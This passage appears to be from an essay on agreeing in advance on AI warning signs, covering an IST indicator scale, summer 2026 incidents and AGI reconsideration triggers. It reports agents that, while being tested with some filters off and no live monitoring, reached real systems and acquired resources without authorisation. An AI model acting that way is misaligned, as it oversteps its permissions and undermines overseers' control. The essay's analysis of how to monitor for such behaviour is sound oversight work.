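If arguments change people's views so little, people could instead agree beforehand on what to watch for. IST distinguishes indicators, which are worrying kinds of behaviour, from indications, which are documented cases of that behaviour. Its indicators include deception, self-preservation and acquiring resources without authorisation. Its scale runs from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, where the means of control have fundamentally broken down.

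IST placed the incidents of summer 2026 at Level 2. They had spread from test environments to real systems, and several showed the same indicator, unauthorised acquisition of resources. The classification takes some judgement, because every one of these agents was being tested when it reached the outside world. IST also notes that in every case some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some path to the internet. A reader could reasonably take this as a warning about testing practices as much as about the models.

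Another weakness of a list of alarming incidents is that it can only grow. As companies run more agents, they will record more incidents even if each agent becomes safer. Anthropic's review avoids this problem by giving the total number of runs as well as the number that went wrong, so a later review could show an improvement. Few of the other disclosures allow that comparison.

Sarma and colleagues propose triggers that are easier to check. They write that people who expect AGI to be decades away should reconsider if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic's nearest equivalent to the second trigger is the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision, which was 26 percent in August 2026. That is one company's measure of its own work,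 and whether it matches the trigger depends on what "substantially" means.

Both triggers concern what AI systems can do and don't measure what they would do with that ability. They are also only prompts to reconsider. To test whether society will respond, someone with the power to stop a system would have to state in advance what they will do when the figure passes 50 percent, and then let others see whether they do it.
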